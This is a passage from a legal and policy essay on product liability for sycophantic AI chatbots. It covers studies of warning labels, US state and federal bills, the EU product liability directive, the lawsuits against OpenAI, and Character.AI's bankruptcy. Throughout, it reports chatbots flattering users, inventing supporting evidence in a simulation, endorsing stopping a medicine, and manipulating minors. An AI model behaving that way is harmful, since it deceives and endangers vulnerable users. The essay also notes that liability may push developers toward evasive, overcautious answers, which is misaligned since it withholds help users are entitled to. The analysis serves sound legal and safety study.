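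Even a perfectly rational user might not be safe from a sycophantic chatbot. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated users who update their beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. Each user starts out undecided between a true claim and a false one and states an opinion in each of 100 rounds. With probability π, the chatbot gives whichever reply best supports that opinion, even if it has to invent evidence. Otherwise it reports a randomly chosen piece of real evidence. The researchers counted how often users became at least 99% sure of the false claim.

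Warning simulated users that the chatbot might be sycophantic made them go wrong much less often. But for values of π from 0.1 to 0.5, they still went wrong more often than users of an impartial chatbot. Above that range the danger fell, because constant flattery is easy to detect. Warned users found it harder to detect flattery from a chatbot that only selected among true facts than from one that made things up. If real people behave at all similarly, a developer that removes only the most blatant sycophancy could leave the kind that warnings address least well. These results don't establish how large the effects are in real people, who are unlikely to process a warning as perfectly as the simulated users did.

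### Experiments on warnings

The best test so far is *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked 2,610 people to discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to treat their behavior as justified. They randomly assigned each person to one of four groups, which differed only in the banner above the chat. The first group saw no banner. The second read that the chatbot was AI, not human. The third also read that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, and the fourth read all of this and that such agreement had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

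The statement that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. The two explicit warnings lowered people's trust in the chatbot by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, depending on the measure, and made them less inclined to use it again. But the warnings did not reliably make people less sure they had been in the right, or more willing to repair the relationship. People felt just as understood by the chatbot with a warning as without one.

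These results do not rule out a small benefit. The data are compatible with a reduction of up to about 0.2 standard deviations in people's belief that they were right. Even with a reduction that large, a random person who had seen the strongest warning would feel less in the right than a random person who had seen none only about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The experiment also involved a single short conversation about a personal conflict, and a warning about insulin might frighten people more.

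A warning about a specific reply might work better than a banner. In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that uses a second model to check each chatbot reply and flag problems such as flattery or overconfidence. For one week, 45 frequent users chatted normally while the extension recorded its flags without showing them. In the second week, they could see the flags. Afterward, 44 of the 45 said the tool had made them more aware of possible harms.

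Participants' behavior changed much less. They challenged, checked or asked for sources after 8.7% of flagged replies in the first week and 10.8% in the second, a difference that was not statistically significant. Outright challenges and corrections rose from 2.4% to 6.2%, which is more encouraging, but there was no separate control group, and the researchers paid participants extra for rating the flags. The tool also flagged about 44% of replies, so often that people might learn to ignore it. Participants rated 80% of the flags about relying on a chatbot for health or legal advice as helpful, but only 58% of those about flattery.

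Warnings can also backfire by making people feel safer. In Elangovan and colleagues' study, some participants said they were more comfortable trusting replies the tool had not flagged, and participants reported seeking alternative viewpoints less often in the second week than in the first. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarizes a randomized experiment in which 400 people answered logic and estimation questions with AI advice. A constant disclaimer and two other interventions made people rely less on bad advice in some conditions but generally did not help them tell good advice from bad. Some participants became more confident after wrongly trusting or rejecting the advice.

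This research creates a problem for both sides. The Shamblins must persuade a jury that a warning would have changed what their son did, and OpenAI could cite Ibrahim and colleagues to argue that it probably would not have. But a company that persuades a jury that warnings about sycophancy do not work can no longer argue that its own warnings made an agreeable model reasonably safe. If plaintiffs can show that a better model was feasible, the research therefore helps their design claim more than it hurts their warning claim.

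### A warning does not excuse a bad design

Warnings once carried more legal weight. Under comment j to section 402A of the Second Restatement, a seller could assume that people would read and follow a warning, and a product that was safe when they did was not defective. Comment l to section 2 of the Third Restatement rejects that approach. A seller must design a danger out of a product if it reasonably can, and a warning that leaves a significant risk is not "a substitute for the provision of a reasonably safe design."

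In *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998), the Texas Supreme Court upheld a finding that a tire was defective even though its label warned against the misuse that led to the injury. Roberto Martinez was mounting a 16-inch tire on a 16.5-inch rim when the tire exploded. Its red and yellow label told people never to do this and showed a worker being thrown into the air. Martinez did not claim that the label was inadequate, but argued that a stronger wire in the tire's edge, which competitors already used, would have prevented the explosion. The jury agreed and put his family's losses at $5.5 million. The court upheld the finding partly because people often fail to follow even basic warnings, and one of the manufacturer's engineers had accepted that people may miss a warning but always encounter the design.

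The label still counted as one factor in judging the tire, and the small number of accidents reported with that label might have persuaded a different jury. Under Comment l, an adequate warning is normally enough when no safer design is reasonably available. A chatbot developer could argue that nobody knows how to eliminate sycophancy. That would justify warning about whatever sycophancy remains after reasonable training, but not simply adding a banner to an unchanged model.

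### Adults who want an agreeable companion

The developer's better argument is that adults should be free to choose. They buy whiskey and go rock climbing, and some of them want a companion chatbot that takes their side. If the company tells them plainly what they are getting, it seems disrespectful for a court to decide that they should have a more critical one. The Texas Legislature has accepted a version of this argument for alcohol, tobacco and butter, by protecting sellers of certain common products that ordinary consumers know to be unsafe.

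This argument works for some products. An adult who turns on a clearly labeled setting for uncritical encouragement and is then embarrassed by reading a bad poem in public should have no claim. But most people who talked to GPT-4o used OpenAI's default version. Drinkers also know roughly how alcohol affects their judgment, while people who know that a chatbot flatters them may not know that the flattery affects them. In the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who had read exactly that information were influenced about as much as people who had not.

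Respecting a user's choice also does not require agreeing with everything they say, because a companion can be kind about someone's poems without approving of their decision to stop insulin. Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her, had not made any choice for the product to respect.

### What disclosure laws require

A California statute, SB 243, has required some warnings since January 2026. It covers companion chatbots, meaning systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, and excludes bots that only handle tasks such as customer service. If a reasonable person might think they were talking to a human, the operator must disclose that they are not. Operators must also have and publish a procedure for responding to talk of suicide, including referrals to crisis services. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user at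 least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. The operator must also disclose that companion chatbots may be unsuitable for some minors.

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. New York also requires reminders, and Washington's HB 2225 regulates companion chatbots.

SB 243 does not require a warning about sycophancy, so a developer could comply with every notice requirement and still face a claim that it should have given one. The law's central disclosure resembles the banner that had no detectable effect in the experiment, although Ibrahim and colleagues did not test reminders to take a break or referrals to crisis services. The law would not have applied to Adam Raine or Alice Carrier, who both died before California enacted it.

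### The October 2026 suits by eight states

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. All but Arizona's are Republicans, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Bernard and Hendrix report that the states use the same lawyers and the complaints contain long identical passages.

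The eight states suing OpenAI mainly allege that it told parents and other consumers that ChatGPT was safe and trustworthy when it was not. They cite the app's age ratings of 12 or 13 and over, and say OpenAI broke a pledge to spend more of its computing power on safety research. They also allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

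The states allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT overly agreeable and had it simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it longer, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant* explains the theory that this trust makes bad advice more influential when the user is vulnerable. Iowa relies on its Consumer Fraud Act, while Arizona challenges ChatGPT's marketing and design.

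The states want court orders changing how ChatGPT works, along with civil penalties and damages. OpenAI points to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users, and says no system can be perfect. As of early December, no court appears to have ruled on these allegations.

A deception claim concerns what the company led people to believe, while a failure-to-warn claim concerns what people needed to know to use the product safely. A company that never advertised its chatbot as safe could still be liable for failing to warn the user in the medication case, and a company that falsely advertised reliable medical advice could owe penalties even if nobody was hospitalized. A state enforcing a consumer protection law usually does not have to trace one person's injury to one missing warning, a step that the experiments make so difficult for private plaintiffs. These laws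 also commonly cover services, so it matters less whether ChatGPT is a product.

OpenAI can respond to a deception claim by arguing that a word like "safe" is too vague to be false, or that its notices that the chatbot can make mistakes corrected any misunderstanding. The states could reply that a small line near the text box does not correct a company's public assurances to parents.

Deception and failure-to-warn claims overlap when a company is accused of deceiving users by not disclosing a risk. The eight states accuse OpenAI of failing to disclose known risks. This resembles a failure-to-warn claim, but under consumer protection law the states would generally argue that the omission made OpenAI's other statements misleading. Florida, which sued in June 2026, makes both kinds of claim. According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026),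 it alleges deceptive practices, for which it seeks up to $10,000 per violation, as well as negligence, strict liability and fraudulent misrepresentation. It also alleges that OpenAI failed to warn users about self-harm, violence, cognitive decline and addiction, according to State AG Report's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. If OpenAI stopped calling ChatGPT safe, future deception claims would be weaker, but users would know no more about those dangers.

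## Statutes that treat AI systems as products

A legislature can declare that software is a product, so that judges don't have to decide the question by analogy to things like electricity and mushroom guides. The European Union has done so in a directive that applies from December 2026, and a bill in the US Senate would do the same. California and Washington have passed narrower laws that change particular parts of a chatbot lawsuit.

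### What the EU directive covers

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a 1985 directive that did not mention software. It makes manufacturers liable without proof of fault, and article 4 includes software in its definition of a product. One of its recitals, the introductory paragraphs that guide interpretation, adds that software counts whether it runs on the user's device or in the cloud, and treats a company that provides an AI system as a manufacturer. OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is a service would therefore be of little use in Europe.

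The same recital states that information is not a product, so the rules do not apply to the contents of an e-book. European courts therefore face a version of the problem in *Winter*. In *Krone* (2021), decided under the old directive, an Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. One reader had a toxic reaction. The EU's Court of Justice held that inaccurate health advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

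A developer would compare its chatbot's advice about medicines with that column. The user has a better answer than the newspaper's reader did, because under the directive software can cause damage "through its execution," and a chatbot writes its replies when it runs. A tendency to agree with everyone is also easier to describe as a software fault than a single false statement is. Still, European judges will have to decide how to distinguish information from software, and the directive contains little guidance on this.

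The directive covers death and personal injury, including "medically recognised damage to psychological health." A recital says the damage must affect the victim's general state of health and could require treatment. Someone whose psychosis became worse because a chatbot endorsed their delusions could therefore claim without a physical injury. Ordinary distress would not qualify, nor would money lost on a business plan that the chatbot had praised.

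### When a product is defective in Europe

Under article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. This resembles the American consumer expectations test, but it depends on what the public at large is entitled to expect, which can be more than people actually expect. So a developer could not lower the standard just by showing that everyone now knows chatbots flatter people.

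Courts must consider all the circumstances, including how the company presents the product, who it is for and how people will foreseeably use it. Foreseeable use includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances," such as the predictable behavior of children. A company cannot make a defective product safe by adding warnings. Courts also consider recalls and other safety measures, including the company's own. A rollback like OpenAI's in April 2025 would therefore count as evidence, but it would not create a presumption that the withdrawn version was defective.

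Article 7 also mentions a product's ability to keep learning after release. This factor may matter less for chatbots, since most do not retrain themselves during a conversation, though memory can change how a chatbot treats someone over time. The accompanying recital is more useful to plaintiffs because, under it, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior remains liable for the harm that behavior causes. This largely answers the objection that nobody at the company chose to make the chatbot sycophantic.

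The directive does not require the injured person to propose an alternative design. But a better product does not by itself prove that an earlier one was defective, so an injured person would need more than GPT-5's lower sycophancy score to show that GPT-4o was defective.

### Evidence, presumptions and the state of the art

European claimants often have much weaker rights to company documents than American plaintiffs do. Article 9 narrows that gap by letting a court order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible. Disclosure is subject to limits that protect trade secrets. The company may have to create a new document by compiling or classifying what it already has. A court could probably make a developer assemble its scattered test results on sycophancy, but might not be able to make it run a new test.

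The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Article 10 then offers several presumptions, all of which the defendant can rebut:

- The court presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned.
- The court presumes causation if the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect.
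- If technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court presumes a defect, causation or both once the claimant shows that they are likely.

A recital gives the inner workings of an AI system as an example of such complexity, and the claimant does not have to explain those workings to benefit from the presumption.

The manufacturer has a defense if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This means the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, regardless of what the company knew. The defense seems very unlikely to work for sycophancy, since researchers published ways of measuring it in 2023, but it might work for a harmful tendency that no existing test could have revealed. The relevant period includes the time the product stays under the manufacturer's control, which may last until the company shuts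 it down if the product is a chatbot that the company keeps updating.

### The medication case in Europe

Suppose the user in the medication case lives in Hungary and the developer released the model in January 2027. The directive treats the chatbot as a product and covers the injury that put the user in the hospital. The user gives the court the conversation and the results of sending the same message to the chatbot many times, which should make the claim plausible enough for the court to order disclosure. The user's expert can use any training and test records the developer hands over, and if the developer withholds them, the court presumes a defect.

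The user would then argue that the public is entitled to a chatbot that does not praise people for stopping a prescribed medicine just because they seem to want praise. Neither the notice near the text box about possible mistakes nor the terms of use would protect the developer, because article 15 prevents a manufacturer from limiting this liability by contract. The developer could still argue that the user was careless not to call a doctor, which could reduce or eliminate the award.

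Causation remains difficult to prove. In the earlier worked example, sycophancy caused 100 of the 300 injuries, and a one in three chance is not "likely" in the ordinary sense. The presumption is mainly meant for countries whose usual standard of proof "often calls for a high degree of probability." It may therefore move their courts toward the American rule, which requires only that causation be more likely than not, but no further. A Hungarian user would need much the same personal evidence as an American one.

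The same user in Texas might fail to establish that a chatbot is a product, and even if they succeeded, they would have to prove that a safer alternative design existed. California has not settled the product question either, but its risk-benefit test shifts the burden of proof to the developer once the user shows that the design caused the harm. Under the directive, the claimant keeps the burden unless a presumption applies. American juries can also award punitive damages, whereas the directive provides only for compensation.

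The directive does not reduce a manufacturer's liability when a third party contributes to the harm. Suzanne Adams's estate would still have to prove that ChatGPT's design helped cause her death, but if the estate proved this, OpenAI could not reduce its liability by blaming her son.

### Which countries are ready

A directive generally gives people rights against a private company only after their country has turned it into national law. The deadline for doing so is December 9, 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from about August, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve more countries had draft laws, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands furthest along, and seven had taken initial steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress. Some of the countries with drafts have probably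 finished since then.

The directive is supposed to produce nearly identical rules in every member state, but some differences are appearing. Finland will exclude the state-of-the-art defense entirely, as the directive permits. The Finnish and Swedish drafts also seem to make the presumptions for complex cases easier to obtain, and Reed Smith thinks courts may have to decide whether the directive allows this.

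The new rules apply to products placed on the market after December 8, 2026 (corrected by the EU from December 9), so they will not help anyone injured by GPT-4o in 2025. A chatbot released earlier could still come under the rules if it is substantially modified, because the modified version can count as a new product. An update counts as a substantial modification if it increases the risk and changes the product's original performance in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee. An update that unexpectedly made a model much more sycophantic might well meet both conditions.

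### The AI LEAD Act

US Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act* on September 29, 2025. The bill would let injured people, state attorneys general and the US attorney general sue AI developers in federal court. It would treat every AI system as a product, and it defines "AI system" so broadly that a spreadsheet that forecasts sales might qualify.

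The bill would cover learned dispositions more directly than the EU directive does. It defines "design" to include the choice of training data, training, testing and fine-tuning, as well as "unexpected skills or behaviors that appear in the covered product." Under that definition, Alice Carrier's mother would not need to persuade a judge that sycophancy is part of GPT-4o's design, but she would still have to prove that the design was defective and helped cause her daughter's death.

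A claimant could win by proving a careless design, careless warnings, a broken promise about the product, or a defective condition that made the product unreasonably dangerous. The last is strict liability, which covers products "used or misused in a reasonably foreseeable manner." A claimant alleging a careless design would have to prove a reasonable alternative, as under the Third Restatement, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable." The bill is unclear about whether the same requirement applies to strict liability, because it uses the phrase "unreasonably dangerous," which belongs to the strict liability provision, but refers by number to the provision on careless design.

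A claimant alleging inadequate warnings would have to prove that the developer knew of the risk or should have foreseen it. A developer would not have to warn adults about open and obvious dangers, but the bill presumes that a danger is not obvious to anyone under 18. The bill has no rule reducing damages for a user's carelessness, so courts would have to decide whether state rules on shared fault still apply.

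The bill's list of harms is longer than the EU's and includes financial and reputational injury, emotional distress, and distortion of a person's behavior that a reasonable person would find highly offensive. The user with the failed business plan could sue under it.

Congress cannot remove the First Amendment defense by statute. The bill's findings state that it regulates product liability "without implicating expressive speech," but a judge could disagree. The bill does not mention Section 230, so a developer could still argue for immunity when its chatbot quotes someone else.

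PolicySoup's bill tracker entry, *AI LEAD Act*, lists the proposal as still in the Senate Judiciary Committee. If both chambers don't pass it before the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat has since circulated a separate draft bill that would make it easier to sue AI developers for damages.

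### California and Washington

California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from blaming the harm on the AI acting autonomously. It took effect on January 1, 2026. The California Senate Judiciary Committee listed a federation of labor unions among the bill's supporters. It listed the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology industry group, as opponents.

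The law leaves most of a developer's defenses intact. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. OpenAI could not tell a jury that ChatGPT decided by itself to flatter Adam Raine, but it could argue that nobody could have foreseen the flattery's effect on him. The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted." The ban probably matters more in negligence cases than under strict liability, where lack of intent was never a defense.

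Washington's law is more specific about what a chatbot may write. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) takes effect on January 1, 2027, and covers companion chatbots, including general chatbots that can sustain a relationship with a user. An operator that knows a user is a minor, or aims its chatbot at minors, must take reasonable measures to prevent eight kinds of manipulative technique. These include "excessive praise designed to foster emotional attachment or prolong use," simulating loneliness when a child tries to leave, and encouraging a child to keep things from their parents, which is much like what the Raines accuse ChatGPT of doing.

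Morgan Lewis (2026), another law firm, notes that Washington and Oregon both restrict such techniques more tightly than SB 243, California's companion chatbot law.

The ban on excessive praise is the closest these laws come to naming sycophancy, but it would not help the user in the medication case if that user is an adult. Even if the user is a child, the developer might argue that the praise was a side effect of training on user ratings and was not "designed" to create attachment. The child's lawyers could respond that if a company rewards replies because they bring users back, it has designed the praise to prolong use, but they would need the training records to prove it.

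The law firm Hunton reports that people can sue under the Washington law. They would sue through the state's consumer protection act, which compensates injuries to business or property. The Washington Supreme Court held in *Ambach v. French* (2009) that personal injuries do not qualify. A parent might therefore recover subscription fees under the new law but need an ordinary negligence or product claim to recover for a child's death.

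Laws like Washington's could still strongly affect product cases. Under the AI LEAD Act, a product that violates an applicable safety statute would be defective with respect to the risk the statute addresses. If a legislature banned a specific kind of flattery, a jury would then not have to decide how much of it makes a chatbot defective. The EU directive similarly presumes that a product is defective if it breaks EU or national safety rules.

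### Federal efforts to override state laws

Federal law could preempt, or override, any state law on AI. President Trump has sought this since December 2025. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, a White House plan for a "minimally burdensome national standard," and a proposed Federal Trade Commission statement suggesting that some state AI laws conflict with federal rules. None of these is a statute, and the privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state law. No court appears to have ruled on the commission's theory.

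ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states had kept legislating. Federal pressure may still have had some effect, since Colorado replaced its broad 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May, before any court had ruled on challenges from the Justice Department and xAI.

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a June draft bill from U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported that a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, followed in July. The act would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. By mid-September, the full House had not voted on it or on any of the AI bills that committees approved over the summer,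 according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

The FRONTIER Act would not preempt ordinary product liability, because it preserves generally applicable law. It also preserves rules that protect minors, which should cover Washington's list of manipulative techniques. In November, Trahan proposed going further by making federal law a minimum and letting more protective state laws stand. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the midterm elections, which gave Democrats control of both chambers from January, though the elections could bring a federal standard. For now, preemption poses little risk to the families' lawsuits against OpenAI.

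### Would liability make chatbots safer?

The main argument for treating AI systems as products is that companies will make them safer if they have to pay for the injuries they cause. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, a summary for the bill's sponsors, argues that AI companies often put speed to market ahead of safety. The EU also argues that liability without fault is the only adequate way to share the risks of modern technology fairly.

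A developer's incentive to make a model safer depends on how many injured people recover their losses. In the earlier worked example, sycophancy caused 100 injuries a year at $200,000 each, and a safer model would have cost $5 million. If fewer than 25 people recovered their losses, paying them would cost the developer less than the fix. Most injured people never sue, and many will not realize that a chatbot's praise had anything to do with their injury. Rules that make claims easier to prove help individual plaintiffs, and without them a developer may find it cheaper to leave the model as it is.

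Courts could also award too much. If they could not tell the 100 people injured by sycophancy from the 200 who would have been injured anyway, and compensated all 300, the developer would owe $60 million. It would then have a reason to spend up to three times what the safer model is worth in prevented injuries. Its cheapest response might be to stop answering questions about medicines.

The most serious objection to liability is that it gives developers a reason to make their chatbots say too little. A developer pays damages when a chatbot's advice hurts someone but earns almost nothing extra when the advice saves a life. This is partly why Ramakrishnan favors negligence. Courts could reduce the imbalance by treating evasive answers as a possible defect too. The patient in Gringras's example, whom a chatbot reassured about the symptoms of a tumor, also has a claim worth considering. But people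 can rarely prove what they would have done with advice they never received, so developers would still have some incentive to be cautious.

Legal uncertainty is a weaker objection. Developers can fairly complain that none of these laws specifies an acceptable rate of sycophancy, but they already face that uncertainty under the judge-made law of fifty states, and the EU directive at least classifies them as manufacturers. The AI LEAD Act is meant to make liability more predictable, but it would set only a national minimum, which states could exceed with stricter rules.

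### Small and open-weight developers

Large companies can pay for testing, lawyers and insurance more easily than startups can. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and change, also cannot update or withdraw copies already on other people's computers.

The EU directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A developer would lose the exemption by charging users, or by taking their personal data for most purposes in exchange for the software. A company that builds exempt software into a product it sells is liable for any defect in that software. This division seems sensible, because the company chose the model and can test it before selling it. But the exemption describes software whose source code is open, and many developers publish a model's weights while keeping its training data and methods secret, so a court will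 have to decide whether such a model qualifies.

The AI LEAD Act has no exemption comparable to the EU's. Its definition of a developer would cover a student who posts a modified model online for others to use. The original developer would not be strictly liable for harm caused solely by an unauthorized change, but would remain responsible for a hidden sycophantic tendency already in the model. Congress could protect such students by adopting the EU's exemption, which would not extend to anyone selling a companion app.

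The law firm Barnes & Thornburg raises a separate concern about fairness, because the bill would apply to injuries that happened before it passed if the lawsuit was filed afterward. That would help families whose losses date from 2025, but it would hold developers to rules that did not exist when they trained their models.

### When the developer cannot pay

A plaintiff who wins a judgment can collect little from a company that has no money. Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, after facing several lawsuits over the deaths of minors, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). In early December, the company announced that a buyer had won its platform at auction with a bid of just over $32 million, subject to court approval. The service will keep running under its new owner.

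Buyers in such sales usually take a company's assets free of earlier claims against it. Injured people then have to share the sale price, any insurance and the company's other assets with its other creditors. If 20 families each won the $3 million that the Los Angeles jury awarded K.G.M. in compensation, they would be owed $60 million. The entire $32 million would cover about 53 percent of that, and lenders and bankruptcy lawyers may well be paid first. Megan Garcia had settled nine months before the bankruptcy.

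The prospect of bankruptcy also weakens the incentive to design safer products. A company with $32 million loses the same amount whether the judgment against it is $32 million or $300 million. Companies of that size can make companion apps, which may carry some of the greatest risks.

The AI LEAD Act would let an injured person sue the deployer, the business that runs an AI system, if the developer is insolvent. That could help someone injured by a clinic's chatbot whose developer was insolvent. It would not help Character.AI's users, because the company both developed and ran the chatbot. The EU directive allows but does not require member states to set up compensation funds for victims of insolvent manufacturers, preferably without public money. Neither requires developers to carry insurance.

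A wealthier company further up the supply chain may be the best remaining source of compensation. The EU directive makes the manufacturer of a defective component liable along with the manufacturer of the finished product. Judge Conway allowed a similar claim against Google in *Garcia*. Users of a startup that trains its own model from scratch have no such company to sue.
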